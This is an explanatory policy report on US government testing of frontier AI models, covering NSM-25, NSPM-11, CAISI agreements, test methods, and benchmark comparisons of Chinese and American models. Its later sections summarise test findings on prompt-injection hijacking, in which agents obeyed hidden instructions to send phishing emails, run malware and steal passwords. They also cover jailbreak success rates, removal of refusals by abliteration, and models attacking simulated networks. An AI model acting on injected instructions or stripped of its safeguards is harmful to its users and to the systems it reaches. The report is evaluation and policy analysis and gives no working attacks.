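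The Energy Department got nuclear and radiological risks, which it would test for mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), its nuclear weapons agency. It would have been hard to give this work to anyone else, because a tester has to know real weapon designs to judge whether a chatbot has described one correctly, and a correct answer may be secret. Biden wanted NNSA to have automated tests, an interface for human red-teamers, and legal arrangements for bringing in companies' models quickly. NNSA would test models as supplied and, where appropriate, after extra training that might improve their performance.

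The NSA's AI Security Center would run classified tests of how far a model could speed up offensive cyber operations. No single agency was responsible for classified tests for chemical and biological weapons risks, which three agencies first had to plan. Their plan had to consider how to keep anyone from mistaking the tests for weapons development.

| Deadline | Agency | Task |
|---|---|---|
| February 21, 2025 | NSA | Develop rapid classified tests of models' offensive cyber abilities |
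| February 21, 2025 | Energy | Seek to develop rapid tests for nuclear and radiological risks |
| April 22, 2025 | AISI | Pursue tests of at least two frontier models before release |
| April 22, 2025 | AISI | Issue guidance for developers, and develop or recommend benchmarks of general ability |
| April 22, 2025 | Energy | Complete initial evaluations of a frontier model within 30 days of receiving it |
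| May 22, 2025 | Energy, Homeland Security and AISI | Plan classified chemical and biological tests |
| July 21, 2025 | Energy | Start a pilot project with facilities for those tests |
| July 21, 2025, then yearly | AISI and Energy | Report their findings to the president |

Section 3.3 also set deadlines for related work on biological safety, the last in April 2026. Biden signed the memorandum 88 days before he left office, and all the testing deadlines fell after his departure.

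NSM-25 defined a frontier model as a general-purpose system near the cutting edge of performance on public benchmarks or similar assessments. It set no compute threshold, so AISI could choose a model for its performance, regardless of how much compute its developer had used. The definition is vague, but this matters less because companies had no duties if their models qualified.

### How results were supposed to travel

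Any agency that ran or paid for safety tests had to share the results with AISI within 30 days of finishing, which would make AISI the only office in the government with information on every kind of risk. Sharing was subject to the rules on classified information, and this exception could have been large, since the NSA's most useful findings were likely to be the most secret.

Before the release of the first two models it tested, AISI had to give feedback on them to the developer, the president's national security adviser and other agencies. Its yearly report would summarize the test findings, any fixes it thought necessary and whether they worked, and the quality of the testing methods. The Energy Department had to send a similar yearly assessment of nuclear risks. Both reports went to the president through the national security adviser. The NSA did not have to summarize its findings, but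 it had to describe its activities in an appendix to reports by the Director of National Intelligence and the Defense Department.

If any agency decided that a dual-use foundation model could significantly harm public safety, AISI would tell the developer and pass on recommendations. This would have kept companies from getting conflicting advice from three departments, but section 3.3 did not require them to follow the advice.

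### The TRAINS Taskforce

On November 20, 2024, AISI announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce to coordinate this work. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes it as a way to carry out the memorandum, although section 3.3 does not mention a task force.

AISI chaired the group. The first members came from the Defense Department, including the NSA and the department's digital and AI office; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA; and the National Institutes of Health. The members agreed to lend expertise and equipment, develop new tests, and run joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises. The subjects included critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities, as well as the weapons and cyber risks in section 3.3.

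TRAINS gave AISI, a small institute, access to people it could not have afforded to hire. But the announcement gives the chair no power to order another member to run a test, so AISI still depended on much larger agencies. The group continued after the change of administration and, according to NIST, had participants from more than 10 agencies by May 2026.

### What happened if a developer declined

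The memorandum gave orders to agencies but let companies refuse to take part. It required AISI only to "pursue" tests of two models, "subject to private sector cooperation", so AISI could have complied without testing any if every developer had refused its requests. Five days after Biden signed the memorandum, Locascio described this requirement to NIST's advisers in firmer terms, as an instruction to "test at least two frontier models".

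A company that declined could release its model on schedule and face no penalty. The Energy Department's 30-day period would never start, because it began only when NNSA received the model. Officials could still test the public version after release, or download the weights if the developer published them, but it would be too late to suggest fixes before the public had access.

The government had more influence over companies that wanted to sell to it. NSM-25 left each agency free to evaluate a system it was considering buying, including before public release, and an agency could refuse to buy a model it was not allowed to test. This testing was outside AISI's remit. It assessed whether a product suited the agency's purposes, which might not reveal whether the product could help someone make a weapon.

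### Which tasks agencies completed

According to the public record, the agencies formed TRAINS, and by the end of 2024 AISI had published tests of one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model. These tests probably met the two-model target, although the Anthropic model had gone on sale two days before Biden signed the memorandum.

AISI did not clearly meet the deadline for guidance, because its document on misuse was still a draft. Outsiders cannot check whether agencies met most of the other requirements, because the NSA's cyber tests were classified and the reports by AISI and the Energy Department were for the president, with no requirement to publish even a summary. There is some evidence that NNSA worked with developers. Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 9* notes that NNSA worked with Anthropic in August 2025 to build a tool for detecting when people use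 nuclear weapons knowledge from AI for harmful purposes. This tool monitors how people use a model, so it does not show that NNSA was evaluating new models within 30 days.

### The memorandum's status under Trump

Trump did not rescind NSM-25 when he rescinded the 2023 order on his first day in office, in the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025). Executive Order 14148 also gave the national security adviser 45 days to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend which to rescind. On March 14, 2025, in the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), Trump revoked two of them, on the national security workforce and on arms transfers, but not NSM-25. The law firm WilmerHale's *Assessing Throughlines in the Trump Administration's AI Regulatory Approach* (2025) confirmed in April that NSM-25 had not been rescinded.

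NSM-25 remained formally in force for more than 16 months under Trump, but agencies may not have kept following it. Before the inauguration, Shaw had noted that a president could informally tell agency heads to stop carrying out parts of it. On January 23, Trump also ordered officials to suspend or revise actions taken under the 2023 order that conflicted with his new policy. Biden had issued NSM-25 to fulfill a section of that 2023 order. The growth of TRAINS suggests that cooperation on testing continued, but it does not show whether agencies still felt bound by the deadlines.

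The formal position ended on June 5, 2026. Section 3(f) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 and its associated guidance.

### What NSPM-11 requires

NSPM-11 has four "pillars": adopting AI faster, adapting commercial and open-source products, assuring that they work, and keeping commanders and agency heads accountable for their use. The assurance pillar contains most of the material on testing. Agencies must put AI through "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification", and the systems they adopt must have four qualities:

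- Reliability is performing as required, without failure, under given conditions.
- Robustness is keeping up that performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended conditions.
- Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behavior so that it pursues a given set of objectives.
- Controllability is the ability to monitor a system and correct it when needed.

These are sensible requirements for a military system. A model that hid its actions from its operators would fail on controllability, so the standard overlaps with the older concern about loss of control. But a perfectly reliable and steerable model could still help a malicious user make a pathogen, and a test of the four qualities might not reveal that danger.

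The Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense), acting through the NSA's director, and the Director of National Intelligence had until October 3, 2026, to submit standard testing methods, which could be classified, to two White House officials. A plan for computing facilities, due a month earlier, was to include a national security "test range" for AI if Congress provided the money. Trump also told defense, energy and intelligence officials to partner with "willing" companies to protect the companies' technology. The partnerships could include joint red-teaming.

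Trump rescinded the old guidance immediately but gave officials until September 3 to write a new policy on AI in national security systems. NSM-25's framework had required agencies to identify prohibited uses and to test "high-impact" ones. Until the new policy was written, for up to 90 days, agencies had to rely on existing law and other rules still in force. September 3 was also the deadline for a classified annex and an update of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

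### Contracts and the power to switch a model off

NSM-25 contained little about suppliers that disagreed with the government. NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that the military or intelligence agencies depend on.

A commander would understandably want this clause, but a company that runs a model on its own servers can turn it off whatever the contract says. To remove that ability, an agency would need its own copy of the model on its own machines. The clause could also delay a safety fix, because a developer that discovered after delivery that its model behaved deceptively would need approval before withdrawing or retraining the version in military use.

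Section 3(b) requires defense and intelligence leaders, and the heads of other agencies with national security systems, to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies, as far as the law permits. They can do so "for default", when the supplier has broken the contract, or "for convenience", which requires no breach. The requirement also covers subcontractors. An agency head can grant a waiver of up to a year, for reasons that include testing, but must report it to the White House within 30 days.

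NSPM-11 does not specify how many incidents make a pattern, and the policies it refers to are mostly instructions to agencies, so a supplier may struggle to know what would violate them. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the four pillars to become contract requirements, which might make this clearer.

A dispute with Anthropic explains much of this language. The company had refused to drop contract terms barring the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. On February 27, 2026, Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then moved to have the company designated a supply-chain risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The dispute also reached the Energy Department,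 the agency responsible for nuclear testing, which began reviewing all its Anthropic contracts, Exchange Monitor reported. The NSA was still using Anthropic's Claude Mythos in June, and Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* identified the waiver as a way for it to continue doing so.

### Who lost the testing role

NSPM-11 is not addressed to the Commerce Department and gives no task to the department's testing center, by then called CAISI. Vinh Nguyen, a former NSA official, concludes in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, an article written with Horowitz, that Trump brought testing "in-house" from NIST.

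That description conflates agencies' tests of the AI they use with tests for danger to the public. NSM-25 already made agencies responsible for the first kind. The public text of NSPM-11 drops the list of tests of the second kind, and with it assignments for CAISI and several other agencies. It does not require the Energy Department to test commercial models for nuclear risk, Homeland Security to help with biological tests, or anyone to report the dangers of new models to the president each year. The classified annex may restore some of these requirements.

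CAISI lost a presidential assignment and its formal claim to other agencies' test results, but it kept testing because its mission from Lutnick did not depend on NSM-25. A month before Trump signed the new memorandum, CAISI made agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the agreements a sharp change from the administration's earlier approach. Trump had also signed an order on June 2 about reviewing models before release.

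### The administration's reasons and the objections

In its fact sheet, the White House called NSM-25 outdated and said it had burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and encouraged dangerous dependence on single suppliers. The complaint about mandates has some basis, since Biden had listed discrimination and bias among the risks agencies must manage. The complaint about suppliers has little support in the text of NSM-25, which called for simpler purchasing so that more companies could compete. Agencies may still have come to depend on one supplier in practice.

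The administration also wanted agencies to adopt AI faster. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) argues that policy shifted decisively from putting governance first to putting speed first. In his half of the article with Nguyen, former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz finds more continuity than change, because both presidents kept humans in the chain of command responsible. He doubts that people will trust this White House to apply the accountability rules, and asks how the country benefits from losing the technology of a leading AI company.

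Civil liberties groups were harsher. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded hearings on whether the rush to adopt AI would leave Americans exposed, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. Nguyen makes the narrower criticism that NSPM-11 forbids unlawful surveillance without settling whether companies, the president, the courts or Congress set the limits. He wants Congress to write the main protections into law.

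### The five questions applied to both memoranda

The largest difference between the memoranda is that a developer could decline AISI's tests under NSM-25 without penalty, while a supplier that resists the government's terms under NSPM-11 can lose its contracts.

| Question | NSM-25 | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it command? | Federal agencies, including Commerce | National security agencies and White House offices, but not Commerce |
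| What law backs it? | The president's authority over agencies, and the agencies' existing powers | The same, plus the government's rights under its contracts |
| What does refusal cost? | Nothing for a developer that declines a test | Possible loss of national security contracts, but nothing for a company that has none |
| Did anyone carry it out? | Agencies formed TRAINS and AISI tested models, but outsiders cannot check the classified tests or the reports to the president | The rescission took effect at once, but the annex is classified and the testing methods may be too |
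| How easily can someone undo it? | A later president could rescind it by signature, and Trump did | A later president can do the same, but that would not restore contracts already ended |

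## Testing models by agreement with their developers

The federal testing center made its first two agreements with developers in August 2024 and had five by May 2026. The government has not published most of what it learned under them. Nearly all the results it has published concern Chinese models with downloadable weights, which it could test without anyone's agreement.

### The agreements of 2024 and 2026

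On August 29, 2024, AISI announced memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after release. NIST did not define "major". AISI and the companies would also research ways to measure and reduce risks, and AISI planned to suggest safety improvements with its British counterpart. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as not legally binding.

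The center later renegotiated both memoranda to fit Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. In May 2026 a spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs". The administration did not disclose the details, as *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* pointed out that month, so outsiders cannot compare the old and new terms. NIST described the partnerships mostly in terms of safety in 2024, but in 2026 it wrote about national security and "the state of international AI competition".

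On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements provide for tests before release, assessments afterward and joint research, and they allow testing in classified settings. NIST said CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. NIST did not name the models or say whether several tests of one model count separately. By then CAISI had published reports on at most seven models, so more than 30 evaluations had no public report.

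The Congressional Research Service found two gaps in the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements did not cover every frontier company, and they did not provide for public transparency about the tests. The three new agreements extended coverage to more of these companies, though the announcement did not include Meta, one of the seven companies that made the 2023 commitments. Nothing NIST has disclosed suggests that the new agreements provide for public transparency.

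The public terms also do not let the government delay a release. NIST's two announcements mention access, research, feedback and "voluntary product improvements", but no pass mark, minimum testing period or approval step. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* suggests that testing before release would let the government decide which models are fit for wider distribution, which goes well beyond what NIST announced. An unpublished clause could give the government more power, but it would be hard to enforce in a memorandum that does not bind the company.

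Developers hold models back for their own reasons, so the unreleased models among the 40 evaluations are not evidence of a veto either. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis published by Anthropic, reports that the company chose to limit its Claude Mythos Preview to trusted cyber defenders. The White House objected that spring to Anthropic's plan to give another 70 organizations access to Mythos, but no public account connects that objection to a right under the testing agreement.

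### How the center runs a test

CAISI has not published a full account of any recent test under these agreements. But its reports on Chinese models compare them with American ones and describe how CAISI tests both.

Developers have two main ways to stop a model from helping with dangerous requests: they can train it to refuse, and they can add separate filters that block suspicious questions or answers. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers used cloud services to access versions of Mythos Preview, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that, unlike the public versions, had the filters switched off. The models' trained refusals stayed active, so the scores may understate what the models could do with no safeguards.

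To test an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights, CAISI downloads the weights and runs the model on its own cloud servers. It then checks its setup by repeating one or two of the developer's published tests. If its score is close to the developer's, a configuration error is less likely to explain a later bad result.

The testers next choose the tasks. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* argues that the market, not the government, should develop standard AI tests, but CAISI already uses many tests built by outsiders. Its main test of hacking skill in 2026, ExploitBench, came from Carnegie Mellon University, and one of its science tests came from OpenAI. CAISI also keeps some of its own tests private, which prevents developers from training models on the answers. One of these is PortBench, in which a model must rewrite a command-line program in a different programming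 language.

In many tasks the model works as an agent, taking a series of actions with software tools. CAISI gives each model a similar framework and a budget, which it measures in weighted tokens:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

Suppose an agent writes 400,000 tokens and reads one million distinct tokens. Its total input is 15 million tokens because it rereads earlier material at each step. The weighted total is 400,000 + 230,000 + 300,000 = 930,000, just under PortBench's one-million budget. A model that needs more tokens to reach an answer can fail because it runs out of budget.

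To combine the results, CAISI borrows item response theory from the design of school exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, then finds the values that best fit the observed results under the rule

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI rates models' ability on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. CAISI (2026) put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time. This method can compare models that were not all given the same tests, but it reduces each model to one number. A model that is strong at mathematics and weak at hacking can get the same overall score as one with the opposite strengths.

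After testing a model under an agreement, the center can send its findings to the developer, which decides what to change. Specialists from other agencies may also take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce.

NIST did not promise to publish test results when it announced the agreements. In late 2024, AISI and the UK institute published joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, models that developers have long since surpassed. Since then, every assessment of a new model that NIST has listed for the center has been of a Chinese model. The center's most recent published information on American models is therefore in the comparison columns of those reports.

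### How far behind the Chinese models were

Under Trump's AI Action Plan, CAISI was to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results. The first report came out on September 30, 2025, and covered DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 (a later version of R1) and V3.1. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat V3.1 on almost all the performance tests. In software engineering and cybersecurity, the best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks.

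Later reports expressed the gap in months. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 in April 2026 and judged it about as capable as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. DeepSeek's own results had suggested a lag of about two months. Three months later, CAISI found GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, comparable to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, a lag of about six months. In cybersecurity alone, GLM-5.2 was similar to Opus 4.6, released only four months before it.

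Some of the apparent narrowing of the gap from eight months to six could come from CAISI's use of different tests. The DeepSeek V4 suite included abstract reasoning, where V4 scored 46 percent against GPT-5.5's 79 percent. The GLM-5.2 results omit abstract reasoning and add ExploitBench.

GLM-5.2 was also much further behind on some tasks than on others. The figures below are percentages, and CAISI gives margins of error of one to five points.

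| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive-Diamond | PortBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 | 39.3 | 41.7 | 91.4 |
| Mythos Preview | 57.2 | 65.6 | 80.1 | 92.9 |
| Opus 4.8 | 38.1 | 48.4 | 60.7 | 90.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 | 70.5 | 78.0 | 95.5 |

CTF-Archive-Diamond is a set of 285 difficult hacking puzzles, and GPQA-Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions. The models score so close to the maximum on GPQA-Diamond that it barely separates them. PortBench, a private benchmark, separates them clearly, with GLM-5.2 getting about half of Mythos Preview's score.

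### The choice of comparison models

CAISI's headline findings depend on which American models it compares the Chinese ones with. The best example is its December 2025 report on Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI emphasized that Kimi lagged behind leading American models, and it did mostly lag behind GPT-5. But a company that wants to run a model on its own servers cannot use GPT-5, because OpenAI has not published the weights. Such a company could use gpt-oss, the American open-weight model in the report, but Kimi beat gpt-oss on seven of the eight benchmarks.

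| Benchmark | GPT-5 | gpt-oss | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 65.6 | 42.2 | 50.5 |
| Cybench (cyber) | 73.5 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 42.6 | 56.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.8 | 85.5 | 89.3 |
| MMMLU (knowledge) | 87.7 | 77.7 | 83.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 71.2 | 83.8 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.3 | 93.1 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 72.9 | 84.3 |

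CAISI published the gpt-oss scores and acknowledged that Kimi had improved on earlier open-weight models. Comparing Kimi with GPT-5 shows which country has the strongest models, while comparing it with gpt-oss is more relevant to a business choosing software.

The cost findings are even more sensitive to this choice. In 2025 CAISI reported that one American model cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. In 2026 it found DeepSeek V4 cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model left after CAISI excluded those that performed significantly worse or cost much more per token. CAISI also counted only the cost of tasks that both models solved, so a model that is expensive to run on tasks it fails would look cheaper than it is.

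CAISI committed to its benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 before it saw the results, which is a good answer to the suspicion that it picks tests to make Chinese models look bad. DeepSeek chose the tests in its own report, so it had more room to select flattering ones. But committing in advance does not show whether the benchmarks fairly represent what people use models for.

The politics around the reports are another reason to examine the comparisons closely. Lutnick cited the 2025 evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates" and called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The tests support the first claim for the models of that time, but benchmark scores alone cannot establish the second, which is a judgment about policy. The center would be easier to trust as an impartial judge if it published equally detailed reports on the weaknesses of American models.

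### What the tests found about attacks and safeguards

Several of the tests measured whether outsiders could make a model act against its user. In a hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email, so that the agent follows them instead of the user's request. In 2025, agents running DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents running American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

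GLM-5.2 did much better nine months later. CAISI hid 31 publicly known attacks in emails, calendar events and documents, and none hijacked the model. When an automated system searched for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed American ones. These results undercut any general claim that Chinese models are easy to hijack.

Testers also tried jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to answer a request it should refuse. In 2025, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94 percent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building a working exploit and stated no malicious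 purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more readily than the American models did. CAISI scored how fully the model answered those questions and did not check whether the answers were correct, so this result does not show that GLM-5.2 could help someone make a weapon.

The most detailed cyber results come from a joint test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 by CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute, published as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The testers first ran ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks based on real flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome. The model receives a flawed version of the software and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. It earns partial credit for each stage, from crashing the program to running arbitrary code. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent but never reached the most serious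 stage. The most capable models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

The testers then put Kimi K3 in a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models.

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, which is more worrying than its average result. An attacker can keep trying, and if the true success rate is 10 percent, ten attempts have about a 65 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9^10). But one success in ten is weak evidence about the true rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. The network also had no defenders and an intentional route in, so a well-protected company would be harder to attack.

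Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. According to Fasano and colleagues, CAISI published an assessment on September 17 that called it the "most cyber-capable" open-weight model. In simulated tests they ran at Anthropic, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time but never worked against protected Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and was comparing the model with its own products, so an independent replication would be useful. The result is consistent with CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 would help build exploits without refusing.

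### Limits on what a test can show

A success in one of these tests is stronger evidence than a failure. A model that breaks into a simulated network can do so under those conditions, but if it fails, the testers may have used a poor prompt or stopped too early. For example, GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 percent lower when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. An attacker with months to experiment may also find a better setup than testers who have a few weeks.

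Testers often have even less time than that. UK AISI and CAISI published what they called a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 a week after Moonshot released the model. Moonshot's hosting also restricted which tests they could run, so they estimated the model's overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, with a wider margin of error.

Scores can also shift between tests of the same model. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4 percent on ExploitBench in one report and at 24 percent in the joint report six days later. The difference is too small to change either conclusion, but it is larger than the first report's stated margin of error, so a gap of two or three points between models is weak evidence of a real difference.

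A test covers one version of a model, and the developer may change the model afterward. The agreements help by allowing assessments both before and after release, but none of their public terms require a company to report each change or have a revised model retested before customers use it.

Later changes are a bigger problem for open-weight models. Anyone with the weights can train away the refusals, a process called abliteration. CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards only with prompts and did not test altered versions, so it described the results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

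### The reported halt in publication

On June 9, 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews. The story, which Gizmodo relayed in *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, relied on unnamed sources and identified National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials. The pause was to last while agencies carried out Trump's June 2 order, under which companies could give the government up to 30 days' access before a wider release. CAISI was expected to continue testing internally and working with other agencies.

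The reported reason was concern that people could use advanced models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. This concern has some merit, since a detailed report on an unreleased model could tell attackers what to try. But CAISI could leave out dangerous details and still publish scores, as it did for Mythos Preview in July. A complete halt would also have prevented outsiders from checking the center's methods.

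In a June 26 letter (Senator Budd's office, 2026), Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios to let the center publish "to the extent possible". He argued that publishing findings helps other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. He also wanted the center to work alongside the NSA.

The center then published at least three more assessments. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, a week after the *Journal*'s story, so CAISI must have done all its work on that model after the reported instruction. It completed the assessment on July 8 and published it on July 17 (CAISI, 2026). It published its report on Kimi K3 on July 23 and its report on GLM-5.3 in September.

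The November 8 Associated Press report, carried by ABC News, said the center had stopped publishing its research and noted that Congress had begun asking why in August. But the center has published some research since June, so the report is wrong to say it had stopped if that is meant to cover the whole period.

Most likely, the instruction was narrower than a ban on all publication, or officials soon made exceptions. All three later reports concern Chinese models, which the AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to write about, and two of them describe models whose weights were already public. The dates fit less well with a pause that ended once agencies had carried out the June order, because the order gave them until August 1 to design the new tests and CAISI published two of the reports in July. The explanation is an inference, because no public document gives the instruction's terms.

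If the halt applied only to American models, it made little visible difference to outsiders, because the center had not published a separate report on a new American model since 2024, although its agreements gave it access to such models.

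## What the 2025 administration revoked, kept and replaced

Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, as he had promised. That ended the duty to report test results, the only part of federal testing policy that companies had to obey. Most of the voluntary work continued, partly because revoking an order does not cancel everything agencies have done under it, and partly because the new administration wanted some of that work.

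### How long each kind of measure lasts

A president can revoke a predecessor's executive order immediately, without giving notice, inviting comments or explaining why. Revocation ends the order's instructions to agencies but does not automatically undo what they have already done in response, because a final rule, a signed agreement and a published guide each have their own legal basis.

A final rule is the hardest of these to remove. It keeps the force of law until the agency repeals it, and the Supreme Court wrote in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015) that an agency must repeal a rule by the same procedure it used to issue it. For most rules, that means publishing a proposal, taking comments and explaining the final decision. A court can strike down a repeal if the agency explains it poorly. In 1983, the Supreme Court held that the Reagan administration had not given adequate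 reasons for dropping a rule that required airbags or automatic seatbelts in cars. In 2009, it said that an agency needs good reasons for a new policy but does not have to prove that the new policy is better than the old one.

Congress can also cancel a rule by passing a law. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 makes this easier for recent rules, because the Senate can approve the cancellation by a simple majority without needing 60 votes to end debate. The president must still sign it. Afterward, the agency cannot reissue the rule in "substantially the same" form unless a later law allows it.

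An agreement lasts as long as its terms provide. A contract may require notice or payment before one side leaves. A non-binding memorandum of understanding, like those AISI made with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, lasts as long as both sides want to continue. A change of president does not end either kind of agreement, because the agency is still a party. Voluntary guidance is the easiest to withdraw because an agency can take it off its website, though companies can keep following their copies.

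### The two orders of January 2025

Trump revoked Biden's AI order through Executive Order 14148, which, by his count in the White House's *Executive Order 14236* (2025), rescinded 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. The AI order is item (ggg) on the list, between an order on COVID-19 vaccination requirements for federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank. The White House gave no reason specific to AI. In the opening section, Trump criticized "unpopular, inflationary, illegal, and radical practices" in general and diversity programs in particular. He also told the directors of the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council to review everything agencies had done under the 78 documents.

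Three days later he signed an order about AI alone, *Executive Order 14179* (White House, 2025). It required his science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and the national security adviser to conduct a second review, covering "all policies, directives, regulations, orders, and other actions" taken under Biden's AI order, and to identify any that might hinder American "global AI dominance". Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose doing so.

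The words "or propose" cover final rules, which an agency cannot repeal just because the White House wants them gone. The agency can, however, start the procedure for repealing them. Where a change would take time, Trump told officials to grant whatever exemptions the existing rules allowed in the meantime. He set no deadline for finishing the review and did not require anyone to publish the results. The White House does not appear to have released a list of what its advisers found.

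Biden's AI order had amended a 2015 order that declared a national emergency over malicious cyber activity. In March 2025, Trump reported the revocation of Biden's order to Congress in a letter, printed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), and stated that the cyber emergency "remains in effect". Biden had relied on those emergency powers for his plan to make cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models. The revocation removed the instruction to write that rule but left the powers available.

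### What ended and what continued

| Measure | What it rested on | After January 20, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on training plans, security and red-team results | The 2023 order, using the Defense Production Act | Ended, though BIS could still send surveys |
| Quarterly reporting rule | A BIS proposal | Never made final, so it never bound anyone |
| Reports on foreign cloud customers | A BIS proposal of January 2024 | Not final when Trump took office |
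| AISI | NIST's general statutes | Continued, with a new name from June 2025 |
| Testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | The parties' consent | Continued, and later renegotiated |
| NIST's guide to managing misuse | NIST's general statutes | Stayed in draft |
| NSM-25 | A separate presidential directive | In force until June 2026 |

Ending the reporting duty reduced the number of companies the government could count on hearing from. BIS had expected its rule to cover up to 15 companies, while AISI had agreements with two in January 2025. A developer without an agreement, such as Meta or xAI, could train and release a very large model without telling any federal agency beforehand. But the agreements gave government testers access to the models themselves, while the reports would have contained only what companies wrote about them.

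BIS did not legally need Biden's order to finish its rule, because its power to demand information came from the Defense Production Act. But Trump's appointees were unlikely to use that power this way in 2025. On his first day, Trump also told agencies not to issue any new rule until one of his appointees had reviewed it. The proposal therefore remained unfinished without BIS having to withdraw it.

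Neither January order told BIS to return or destroy the answers companies had given to its 2024 survey, so BIS presumably still has a record of what several leading developers were planning and finding in early 2024. The confidentiality rule still applied to those answers, and nothing public shows whether anyone in the new administration has read them. They would have quickly become less useful as newer models replaced the ones they described.

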